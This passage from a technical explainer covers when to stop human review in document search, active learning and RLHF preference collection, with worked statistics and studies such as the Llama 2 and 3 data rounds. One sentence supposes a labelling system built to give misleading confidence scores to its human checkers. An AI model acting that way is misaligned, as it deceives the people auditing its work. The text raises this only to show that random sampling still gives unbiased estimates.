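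Overshooting the recall target can add a lot of reading, because relevant documents become sparser as a search goes on and each extra point of recall takes more reading than the one before. With 14 hidden documents, the review can't stop until it finds the last one, which may be an unusual document near the bottom of the ranking. Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on nine topics from a fifth of the same Reuters collection, drawing 100 different random samples of each size. On one topic, the worst review with 14 hidden documents took 14 times as much reading as the worst one with 30. On another, where about 3% of articles were relevant, the worst review with 14 ran to round 759 of a possible 805 and took 152,324 readings, nearly as many as reading everything. On that topic, the worst case required the least reading with a sample of 129. Finding 129 relevant articles at random takes about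 4,300 readings, against about 470 for 14, so a few thousand extra readings at the start can protect against having to do a hundred thousand more later.

A larger sample does not always reduce the total reading. Only 0.24% of the articles were about Algeria, so finding each article to hide took about 410 random draws, while the search found every relevant article within 6,400 readings. A larger sample could therefore save little overshoot, and the smallest sample required the least reading. Sample sizes just below a step in the table are also inefficient. With 21 hidden documents, the search must still find all 21, and for most topics this took more reading than using 14.

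Stevenson and Bin-Hezam object that the target and quantile rules require more reading than necessary because they ignore how relevant documents become rarer further down the ranking. The complaint about extra reading is fair, but ignoring the ranking also lets the guarantee hold when the model ranks badly.

### Testing again after a failure

Many teams instead read until some heuristic suggests they are done, then draw a random sample from the unread documents and stop if it contains no relevant ones, or few enough. If it contains too many, they add the sample to the training data, resume the search and test again later. The Broiler Chicken protocol also allows a party to repeat its test after a failure.

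Repeated testing makes an inadequate review more likely to pass, even though each test may be sound by itself. Suppose a test passes an inadequate review 5% of the time. Over ten independent tests, the chance that such a review passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Over twenty, it is 64%. These figures assume that the review doesn't improve between tests. If it does, some of the later passes will be correct.

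Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues (2013) identified the problem in the testing of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness*. Their companion paper, *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013), explains that the score on a test set fluctuates around the true value as training proceeds, so a team that stops when the score first reaches its target is more likely to stop on an overestimate than an underestimate. The paper adds that several commercial products make this mistake too easy by displaying a running graph of the test score.

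Their remedy is to separate training from certification. The team can use any method it likes to decide when to stop training, including biased ones. It then fixes the test sample size, draws a fresh sample and tests once. Earlier peeking can affect whether the model passes, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee a pass provides. However, the test may fail, and a second attempt brings the problem back. Training beyond the target makes failure less likely and also allows a smaller test sample, because a comfortable margin is easier to demonstrate than a narrow one.

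A team that expects to test several times can divide the permitted risk among the tests. Suppose the shop that sorts its customer messages with an AI model checks 150 random labels after each round and stops the first time it finds no errors. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the model has stopped improving, each check has a 4.8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten checks passes is 39%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the shop can limit the risk to 0.5% for each of the ten checks. It then has to find no errors in a sample of 265 labels, instead of 150, before stopping.

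The quantile rule needs no such adjustment, even though the team checks its progress after every document. The required number of finds is fixed before the search starts, and the search can reach it only once, so frequent checks add no chances to pass.

### Extrapolating the curve of finds

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam tried in 2023 to avoid the effort of random sampling by predicting how many relevant documents remain. Their rule estimates how often relevant documents occur at each depth in the top part of the ranking, fits a declining curve to these rates, and extends the curve over the unread documents. One of the four curves they tried comes from petroleum engineering, where it describes the falling output of oil wells.

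The area under the extended curve gives the expected number of relevant documents still to be found. The rule models the actual number with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and takes a cautious upper estimate. If reviewers have found 100 relevant documents and the upper estimate for the rest is 20, recall is at least 100/120, or 83%. Another version also accounts for uncertainty in the curve. On standard collections of medical, legal and other documents, the method reached its recall target without excessive reading in most cases.

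The confidence level of a stopping rule based on a fitted curve is only as reliable as the curve. If a group of relevant documents sits far down the ranking, the documents at the top may not reveal it, and the curve will keep declining smoothly where the group appears. A random sample can detect such a group because it draws documents from every depth.

### Stopping when more evidence would not change the decision

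Recall is the right goal when a party has a duty to hand over documents, but someone searching for an answer may need far fewer of them. Two 2026 papers by Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson base the decision to stop on whether further reading is worthwhile, rather than on a recall target.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) studies stopping rules for reviews of medical diagnostic tests, where the question might be whether a test detects more than 75% of cases. After each relevant study, the main rule recalculates the test's pooled accuracy and a 95% confidence interval, and it stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The dataset contains 135 such questions from published reviews. The rule's conclusion about whether the test detected enough cases matched the conclusion from the full evidence for 92.6% of questions,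 after reading about 26% of the documents and finding 42% of the relevant ones. Its conclusion about whether false alarms stayed below 10% matched for 97% of questions, after reading about 15% of the documents.

A version of the knee method that stops early saved slightly more reading on the first question, where it needed 25% of the documents, and it agreed with the full evidence more often, 98.1% of the time. The confidence rule was better at continuing when the evidence could not settle the question. Its decision to stop or continue was appropriate for 80% of questions, against 58.5% for the knee method. But the confidence rule checks a new 95% interval after every study without correcting for the repeated checks, so some of its wrong verdicts probably come from stopping when an interval looked conclusive by chance.

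The other paper puts a price on reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, consider an applicant deciding whether to file for a patent. One earlier publication of the same idea, known as prior art, is enough to make filing a mistake. Their rule first asks how much better the decision would be, on average, if the applicant knew the truth. This is the expected value of perfect information, and no document can be worth more. The applicant continues reading only while

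(chance that the next document is decisive) × (value of perfect information) > (cost of reading it)

In one of their settings, a right decision adds 0.25 to the applicant's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 0.25, and reading a document subtracts 0.001. An applicant who thinks prior art is as likely as not can expect 0 from deciding immediately and 0.25 from learning the truth first, so perfect information is worth 0.25. Reading another document is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance (0.001/0.25) of being decisive. Prior art becomes less likely as the applicant reads promising documents without finding any. When its probability has dropped to 10%, perfect information is worth only 0.05, so the next document must have at least a 2% chance of being decisive.

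The researchers tested this on 1,000 patent searches, half with known prior art and half constructed to have none. In the setting above, the best version of their rule stopped after an average of 3.3 documents and was right 92.4% of the time. The quantile rule stopped after 2,148 and was always right. After subtracting a penalty for reading, their rule scored 0.209 and the quantile rule scored −1.898.

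That gap depends largely on the assumed reward for a right decision and the assumed cost of reading a document. If a right decision earns 0.25 and each document costs 0.001, any method that reads more than 250 documents loses money, however accurate it is. An applicant with a valuable invention might be happy to pay for 2,148 documents to avoid a one-in-thirteen chance of being wrong. In the paper's medical experiment, where reading a document cost a tenth as much, the advantage was smaller. For a decision-maker who required strong evidence, the best version scored 0.223 and a simple fixed budget scored 0.210. For one willing to act on weak evidence, the fixed budget scored higher, at 0.236 against 0.196.

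### When the reviewer is wrong

All these rules assume the reviewers' judgements are correct. In the analysis by Lewis and colleagues, a relevant document counts as found once a reviewer has read it. If the reviewer mistakenly rejects it, it still counts towards the guaranteed recall, even though the other side in a lawsuit will never receive it.

*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) distinguishes system recall, the share of relevant documents that the search shows to a reviewer, from end-to-end recall, the share that the reviewer also accepts as relevant. If the search shows reviewers 80% of the relevant documents and they accept 80% of those, end-to-end recall is 64%. The quantile rule guarantees only system recall.

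If the person coding the hidden sample wrongly marks an irrelevant document as relevant, the model may rank it near the bottom, and a rule that requires reviewers to find all 14 sampled documents will keep them reading until they reach it. With a sample of 30, reviewers can stop with two such documents unfound. If the coder overlooks relevant documents of a particular kind, none of them enters the sample, and the guarantee covers only the kinds that the coder recognises.

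The 2017 study used 401,960 emails from the administration of Tim Kaine, a former governor of Virginia. Roger Christman, a state archivist, had read and classified all of them to decide which to publish. More than two years later, he classified 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions, and made a different decision on 901. He then judged those 901 a third time, again blind, to settle them. The 2,798 were a stratified sample, drawn at different rates from different groups of emails, so the 32% disagreement is not his error rate for the whole collection.

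Cormack and Grossman then simulated a review in which a model chose the emails and Christman's original decisions trained it. Judged by his later decisions, this review would have matched the recall of reading everything, accepted fewer irrelevant emails, and required substantially less reading. A second experiment used 49 search topics for which three people had independently judged the documents. With one person's judgements as the standard, the model and reviewer together had higher recall and accepted fewer irrelevant documents than either of the other two people.

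The method also included a second check on selected documents. The simulation treated the model as having labelled every document before the bend in the curve of relevant documents found as relevant, and every document after it as irrelevant. Where the reviewer disagreed with the model's label, a second judgement decided. A highly ranked document that the reviewer rejected therefore gets another look, so the method can correct mistakes that a stopping rule alone would miss. It still misses a relevant document if both the model and the reviewer labelled it irrelevant.

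Christman's later judgements also served as the correct answers in the email experiment, so any misunderstanding he held throughout would not appear as an error. The simulation replayed decisions he had made while reading the whole collection. People's judgements can depend on the order in which they see documents and on the share that are relevant, so he might have decided differently if a model had first shown him the emails most likely to be relevant.

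## Stopping active learning when the model's predictions settle

Recall-based rules suit a search, where the aim is to find enough of the relevant documents. A project that labels only to train a model can stop when the model stops improving, but checking for improvement requires a labeled test set, and test labels cost as much as training labels. Researchers have therefore looked for signs in the model itself, such as whether its predictions have stopped changing. These signs need no extra labels, but they don't show whether the existing labels are right.

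### The active learning loop

Active learning follows the usual cycle of labelling and retraining, but the current model picks each batch from a large pool of unlabelled items. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022) report in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* that the most common method is uncertainty sampling, which selects the items the model is least sure about. If the shop's model gives one message a 51% chance of being about billing and another a 99% chance of being about delivery, the employee labels the first.

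Few active learning projects use an algorithmic rule to decide when to stop labelling. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Labelling stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of them, and after a check against a labelled test set in 30%. Only 12% used an algorithmic stopping rule.

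### Agreement between successive models

*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2009) proposes a rule that compares each model with the one before it. The team first draws 2,000 random unlabelled items, called the stop set. After each round, the new model labels the stop set, and the team measures the agreement between its labels and the previous model's. The team stops labelling when the average agreement over the last three pairs of successive models reaches 0.99.

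The measure is Cohen's kappa, which statisticians devised for comparing human annotators and which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the share of items on which the two models agree. Aₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at its usual rates but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

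Suppose the shop only wants to know whether a message is about a return. Two successive models each mark 200 of the 2,000 messages in the stop set as returns, and 190 of these are the same messages. The models disagree on 20 messages, so Aₒ is 99%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.94. This is below the 0.99 cut-off, so labelling continues. The models could disagree on at most three messages and still reach the cut-off. If half of all messages were about returns, they could disagree on ten. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker chose kappa because the right cut-off for plain percentage agreement varied from dataset to dataset.

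They tested the rule on 11 text-labelling tasks, including spam filtering and finding protein names. The table gives averages over all the tasks. The F-measure combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct) with recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| When labelling stops | Labels used | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Successive models agree | 2,152 | 81.7 |
| The model's confidence stops changing | 2,301 | 78.5 |
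| No item in the pool is close to the model's dividing line | 4,477 | 80.9 |
| The model gets over 90% of a new batch right, and no predictions on the pool change | 6,655 | 82.3 |
| The model's confidence falls three times in a row | 21,294 | 62.3 |
| Every item has a label | 28,509 | 81.3 |

The agreement rule used the fewest labels and lost little performance on average, though it lost more on some tasks. For names of DNA, it stopped at 4,020 labels with an F-measure of 82.4, while using all 67,220 labels gave 84.3. A team can raise the threshold to improve performance, but this takes more labels. On one spam collection, a kappa threshold of 0.97 required 224 labels and gave an F-measure of 90.9, while a threshold of 0.995 required 364 labels and gave 96.0.

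*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Grothendieck, 2013) explained part of this success with a proof. If the kappa between two models on the stop set exceeds a threshold T, their F-measures on that set differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T. At T = 0.99 this is about 0.04, or four points on the scale above. The bound covers one step, so small changes can still add up over many rounds. It also limits only the difference between the two scores, so two models that both score 50 can satisfy it.

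### Uncertainty and error stability

Other rules end labelling when the model is confident about every item left in the pool. They work only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy, since labelling will stop too soon if the model is overconfident and may never stop if it is underconfident.

Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, instead limit how much the newest label can have changed the model's expected error. Their rule applies to Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over possible parameter values instead of settling on one set. Each new label shifts that distribution, and the size of the shift caps the change in error. If the error can range from *a* to *b*, then

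|change in expected error| ≤ (b − a) · r

where *r* is computed from the shift and is zero when the distribution doesn't move. Labelling stops when *r* has fallen to a small fraction of its early value, such as 5%.

The correlation between this fraction and the error on test data was above 0.9 in all but one of their experiments. In the exception, the error began to rise again partway through labelling. The bound applies to the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't distinguish a slowly improving model from one that is slowly getting worse. The choice of threshold also matters, because with a neural network the fraction levelled off at about 0.2, so labelling never stopped under thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1.

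### What another label is worth

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets with three kinds of model. They judged each rule by its total cost:

cost = (1 − a) · m · n + j · l

The first part is the cost of the model's mistakes, where *a* is its accuracy, *m* is the cost of one mistake and *n* is the number of predictions it will make in its lifetime. The second part is the cost of labelling, where *j* is the number of labels and *l* is the price of each.

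In one of their examples, a model reads 336,000 mammograms, with an average cost of $10,742 per mistake and $13.60 per label. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, enough to buy 2.7 million labels, so rules that stop late do best. In another, a model picks 2,000 recipients for advertising, and a mistake costs $20 and a label $1. A percentage point of accuracy is worth only $400, enough to buy 400 labels, so rules that stop as soon as accuracy levels off do best.

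The agreement rule was the most dependable across the middle range of costs. In the main experiments, which used support vector machines, it stopped in every run, usually near the point where accuracy levelled off. Its agreement score correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.85, the highest of any rule. A stricter rule, which stops only when no prediction changes between rounds, did well when mistakes were expensive. Two rules based on the model's uncertainty also did well in that case, but they sometimes failed to stop.

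One of the 13 rules stops when the model's predictions match at least 90% of the labels people have just supplied, which is equivalent to a correction rate of 10% or less. With support vector machines, it stopped in 89% of runs, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.53, and it was never the cheapest choice. This was probably partly because each batch had ten items, so a single extra correction moved the rate by ten percentage points. The rule did much better with the other two kinds of model. With neural networks, it replaced the agreement rule as the best choice at mid-range costs, partly because the agreement rule failed to stop on one dataset.

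These results overstate how well the correction-rate rule works, because the reviewer was simulated. The experiments hid the labels of a finished dataset and revealed them on request, so the reviewer never overlooked an error. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, describe this as the usual practice in academic research and add that items which are hard for the model are often hard for people too. A real reviewer may therefore make the most mistakes on the items that uncertainty sampling selects.

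*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) proposes a rule that tracks how smoothly a language model represents the examples it selects, and stops when new ones seem to add little. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, notes that older rules assume every label costs the same, which no longer holds when language models do some of the work. In wildlife monitoring, *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) tested three rules for ending human review of AI-scored data. Looser thresholds saved effort but ended the review before the ecological conclusions had settled, so the paper concludes that deciding when to stop is a matter of weighing trade-offs rather than checking for convergence. A language model that supplies labels can also make the same mistake on every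 similar item, a problem that none of these considerations capture.

### Stable and wrong

Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledge that their rule shows only whether predictions have settled, not whether they are correct. Predictions can settle while most of them are wrong, as happened with prepositions in the early rounds of Pizzorno's parsing project. The test sentences contained 108 prepositions, and the models from rounds two and three each recognised about four, so both must have missed at least 100 of the same ones. Predictions for other kinds of word were still changing, so a rule that covered every word might not have stopped there. The training labels for the common prepositions were right, and with more data the model from round six recognised 97%.

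Wrong training labels can prevent that kind of recovery. Suppose 6% of the shop's messages are complaints about damaged goods, which belong under "returns". The model suggests "delivery" for all of them, and the employee accepts the suggestion because it looks plausible. The next model learns from these labels and makes the same mistake with more confidence. Successive models then agree on every such message, so kappa can reach 1 and the correction rate can reach zero while 6% of the labels are wrong.

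Careless review can make the agreement rule end the work early. If the employee accepts every suggestion, each new label repeats what the model already predicted, so retraining is unlikely to change the predictions much. The rule can then be met even though the employee has corrected nothing. A labelled test set may not reveal the problem if the same employee made it by correcting the same model's suggestions, because it may contain the same errors.

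### What the review queue leaves out

Even a perfect reviewer can produce a misleading correction rate if the model chooses the items. Suppose the shop's model has labelled 10,000 messages with the following results:

| Model's confidence | Messages | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| High | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% |

The employee reviews the 2,000 low-confidence messages and fixes every error. The correction rate is 20%, more than three times the error rate of the whole pool. The 160 remaining errors are all in messages nobody opened, and the correction rate would be the same however many errors those messages contained.

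The size and direction of the distortion depend on how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the low-confidence messages would resemble a random sample and the correction rate would be about 5.6%. If the model were most often wrong when it was confident, the correction rate would understate the overall error rate. Pizzorno avoided the problem by drawing every batch at random, within fixed quotas for short, medium and long sentences, so the correction rate at least described typical sentences.

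Checking only a selected queue of records can hide an AI's most common errors. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) checked a random sample of 293 records that an AI agent had labelled, along with all 35 records that carried a low-confidence label. In the random sample, the auditors added 136 labels that the agent had omitted and removed 30. In the low-confidence records, they removed more labels than they added. Checking only those records would have suggested that the agent applied too many labels, when it more often applied too few. The study therefore estimated the error rate from the random sample alone.

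In the other audit, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model had flagged certain LinkedIn records. Blind human reading of 350 records found eight that the model had flagged wrongly and 62 that it had failed to flag. Reviewing only the flagged records would have missed all 62.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

A project can still concentrate its checking on doubtful items and get a fair estimate of the error rate, provided that it selects items by a lottery with known odds. If item *i* has a probability πᵢ of selection, each error found there counts as 1/πᵢ errors:

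estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ (wᵢ / πᵢ)

The sum runs over the checked items, *N* is the number of items in the pool, and wᵢ is 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right. The formula uses inverse-probability weighting. An item with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts as twenty items, so the weighted total of errors in the sample equals, on average, the number of errors in the pool.

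Before correcting any of the 10,000 messages in the earlier example, the shop checks 400 of the 2,000 low-confidence messages (a selection probability of 0.2) and 400 of the 8,000 high-confidence ones (a selection probability of 0.05). It would typically find 80 errors in the first sample and eight in the second.

- The unweighted rate is 88/800, or 11%, about twice the true figure.
- The weighted estimate is (80/0.2 + 8/0.05)/10,000 = (400 + 160)/10,000, or 5.6%.

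The 95% interval is about 1.3 percentage points either side, slightly narrower than the 1.5 points for a simple random sample of 800.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed a version of the weighting correction for active learning, where each item's chance of selection changes after every label. They found that almost all research in the field used the unweighted average. Their correction works only if every item has some chance of selection. Strict uncertainty sampling gives confident items no chance, and weighting can't correct for their absence. In the shop's case the estimate would be 4% instead of 5.6%, because the 160 confident errors would be missing. Farquhar et al. suggest occasionally picking an item at random and otherwise following the usual strategy. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*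 (2026) uses a similar mixture to decide which language-model labels people should check.

The chance of selection shouldn't be tiny either. If a message the model labels confidently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected, finding an error in its label adds a thousand errors to the estimate, so the estimate will vary widely from sample to sample.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) notes that its sampling design doesn't require the model's confidence scores to be informative. Even a labelling system that had the right answers and was designed to give misleading scores could only increase the amount of human checking needed, not bias the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because the sample is drawn at random, assuming that the people checking it give the right answers.

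Corrections for imperfect checkers need the same care. The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the true error rate from the observed rate, using the checker's detection and overcorrection rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that this correction goes wrong if the checker's rates come from a convenient set of examples and errors are more common in some parts of the collection than in others. If the shop's employee catches 90% of errors in doubtful messages but 40% in confident ones, a detection rate measured on the doubtful messages would be far too high for the pool. Estimating both rates from a random sample with known selection probabilities, weighted in the same way, avoids this problem.

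### Auditing the unreviewed items

Once the employee has worked through the low-confidence queue, they can estimate the error rate in the other 8,000 messages directly by checking a random sample of them. If 2% were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors. That result would give a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 60 to 340 wrong labels among the 8,000. PAC labelling also uses human-checked samples, to set a confidence cut-off with a guarantee on the final error.

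This check should be blind, and the 2,000 messages the employee has already reviewed need their own sample, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol.

In some audits of well-known datasets in the early 2020s, an algorithm flagged labels that looked suspicious, and people checked only those. If the algorithm flags 5% of a dataset and people confirm half of the flags, at least 2.5% of the labels are wrong. This is only a minimum because nobody checked the other 95%. A more sensitive algorithm could find more errors in the same dataset.

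*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit that looked for inconsistencies in the materials of CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks for testing AI systems. Language models labelled the tasks in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 cases where the rounds disagreed. Reviewers also checked 90 of the 1,400 cases where the rounds agreed, without seeing the labels. Tasks that the models had marked as inconsistent were deliberately oversampled for this check.

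The reviewers found two wrong labels, an unweighted rate of 2.2%. Both came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. The weighted estimate is therefore (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels on which the two rounds had agreed.

The audit does not present 0.85% as an upper limit, because the groups where reviewers found no errors may still contain some. Reviewers checked 65 of the 1,251 tasks in those groups. Even if the 65 had been a simple random sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 4.6% for their error rate, or about 58 more wrong labels.

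## How much human feedback is enough: preference data for language models

Chatbot developers often can't label an answer as simply right or wrong, so they ask people which of two answers is better. It is hard to know when they have enough comparisons, because careful people can disagree and the chatbot's answers change each time developers retrain it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions from example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and sometimes edit them. The comparisons train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

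P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, collects comparisons of the new answers, and repeats the cycle.

To test the reward model, the developer sets some comparisons aside and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose, which would happen half the time by chance.

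### Llama 2: fourteen weekly batches

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) describes this process in detail. It gives the size of every batch of comparisons and explains some of the decisions to stop or continue, though newer models have since replaced the ones it covers.

Meta first paid people to write example answers. It stopped at 27,540 because it judged that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. The team also compared 180 human-written answers with answers from a model trained on such examples, and found that the model's were often as good. It concluded that it could move effort from writing answers to comparing them. That was a good reason to change the task, but it doesn't show that 27,540 was the right number. The paper gives no results for smaller or larger sets, and doesn't report how often the model's answer was as good as the human one.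 With a sample of 180, any such rate would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. The total was 1,418,091, and 45% of them came in the last three weeks. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table shows the accuracy of each final reward model on its own subject.

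| The annotator's preference for the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained reward models on increasing amounts of this data, and held-out accuracy was still rising when they had used all of it. They took this as a sign that more comparisons would help. By that measure, they stopped collecting data before they had enough, and they give no rule for stopping at fourteen batches.

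The old comparisons also went out of date. A reward model learns from answers by earlier versions of the chatbot, and its accuracy can fall quickly when a new version's answers differ from those. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of tuning. The rules that stop active learning when a model's predictions settle rely on a fixed set of test items, but here the items are the model's own answers, which change with each round.

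As the chatbot improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. The share of comparisons they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. This shift alone can lower a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose the four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest, make up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 25%, 30% and 35% of a late one. With the helpfulness accuracies in the table, the same reward model would score 68% on the early batch and 62% on the late one.

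Evaluating the finished chatbot also leaves the question open, because the result depends on the judge. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 had overtaken ChatGPT by its third round of RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version won more than 60% of the time. In a human evaluation with different prompts, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. A plan to collect feedback until the model beat ChatGPT could therefore have ended at quite different times depending on the judge.

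### Llama 3: choosing, then editing

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar process. Annotators again chose between two answers, but could then improve the chosen one by editing it or telling the model what to change. The edited answer ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one.

A developer could track how often annotators edit the chosen answer, but a drop in edits would be as ambiguous as a drop in the correction rate. An unedited answer isn't necessarily good, since the annotator may only have preferred it to the alternative.

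Meta trained its reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far. For direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without using a reward model's scores, it mainly used the latest batches. For both, it kept only comparisons in which the annotator rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". That rule would keep 60% of the early batch in the example above but only 35% of the late one, so each usable comparison would cost 1.7 times as much. A team might then stop because usable comparisons had become expensive, even though more of them would still improve the reward model substantially.

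Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved. This focuses effort on the model's weaknesses but makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. The description of the rounds doesn't include a reason for stopping after six.

### What ends collection now

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no rule for when to stop collecting human preferences. Developers may have internal rules, but their published accounts mostly describe contracts, launch decisions and budgets.

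The contract with the data supplier often sets the end date before any data exists. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he updated in September 2026, describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The team spends the first weeks refining the instructions and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. If it doesn't, the team may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in. Postponing is difficult because suppliers schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

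Other developers tie each round to a product launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each version, annotators ranked new answers or rewrote poor ones. Before the public launch in July 2024, versions had to meet thresholds for engagement and for staying in character. Meta then tested eight more versions on random groups of users for seven days each, and seven of the eight increased engagement. These tests help a company choose which version to release, but they don't show whether another batch of comparisons would be worth collecting. People may also chat longer with a model for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its training labels.

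The number of comparisons is also a poor guide to whether there are enough. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal amounts on human and AI-generated comparisons. Between $200 and $400 of AI-generated data was enough for high win rates. Human data matched those rates on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times larger, and on summarisation it didn't match them at any budget tested. One widely used source of human comparisons did much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter.

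Some projects use little or no human labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified preferences to guide AI judges, and produced 26 million comparisons this way. Its method also looks for comparisons that the current reward model gets wrong, so, as in active learning, the error rate on the selected items would not be a reliable estimate for the whole collection. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used no human annotators to build its set of 1.25 million training prompts.

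Formal rules exist for related decisions. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) stops training a reward model when its training loss, a measure of its errors, changes by less than 10% three times in a row. This rule is for deciding when to stop training on existing data, not when to stop collecting more. For correcting AI labels, *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends estimating the AI's error rate, budgeting for people to check that share of the labels, and adding a buffer for errors that an automatic critic fails to flag. A 10% buffer nearly eliminated the remaining performance loss on four of six datasets. Applying this method to preferences would require an error rate, so people would first have to agree on which answer was right.

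### The ceiling set by disagreement

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that in every pair there is one answer most people would prefer, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability *p*. Two annotators agree if both pick it or neither does, so their rate of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

A perfect reward model always gives the higher score to the answer most people prefer. It therefore matches a single annotator's choice with probability *p*, which is the highest accuracy it can consistently achieve on such a test. Solving for *p* gives

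p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between two annotators | Highest measurable accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |

*TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% among three doctoral students on 300 comparisons, and gives 60–75% for reference. Its annotators could also declare a tie, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose annotators always agree on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. Their agreement is still 80%, but a perfect reward model would score only 80%, because it can't predict random choices better than chance. In general, the ceiling lies somewhere between the agreement rate and the figure from the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a study guide, gives 68–75% as a good accuracy for a reward model. A model that scores 75% could be close to its ceiling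 or well below it, depending on how much annotators disagree.

Noise in the test labels also makes progress look smaller. If a reward model agrees with the majority preference on a share *a* of pairs, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators', its measured accuracy is

m = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

When two annotators agree 70% of the time, raising true accuracy *a* from 80% to 90% raises measured accuracy only from 69% to 75%. With 1,000 test comparisons, each measurement has a margin of error of about three points either way. A team that checks every week could easily mistake slow progress for a plateau.

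Asking several people to judge each test pair makes the test labels more reliable. If one person picks the better answer 82% of the time on every pair, the majority vote of three people picks it 91% of the time, and that of five people 95%. This raises the ceiling, which is the score a perfect reward model would get on the test. The team can then train one reward model on half the data and another on all of it, and test both on new answers from the current chatbot. If both score about the same and are near the ceiling, more comparisons of the same kind will add little. If they score about the same but well below the ceiling, the cause may be noisy training labels or a reward model that is too small.

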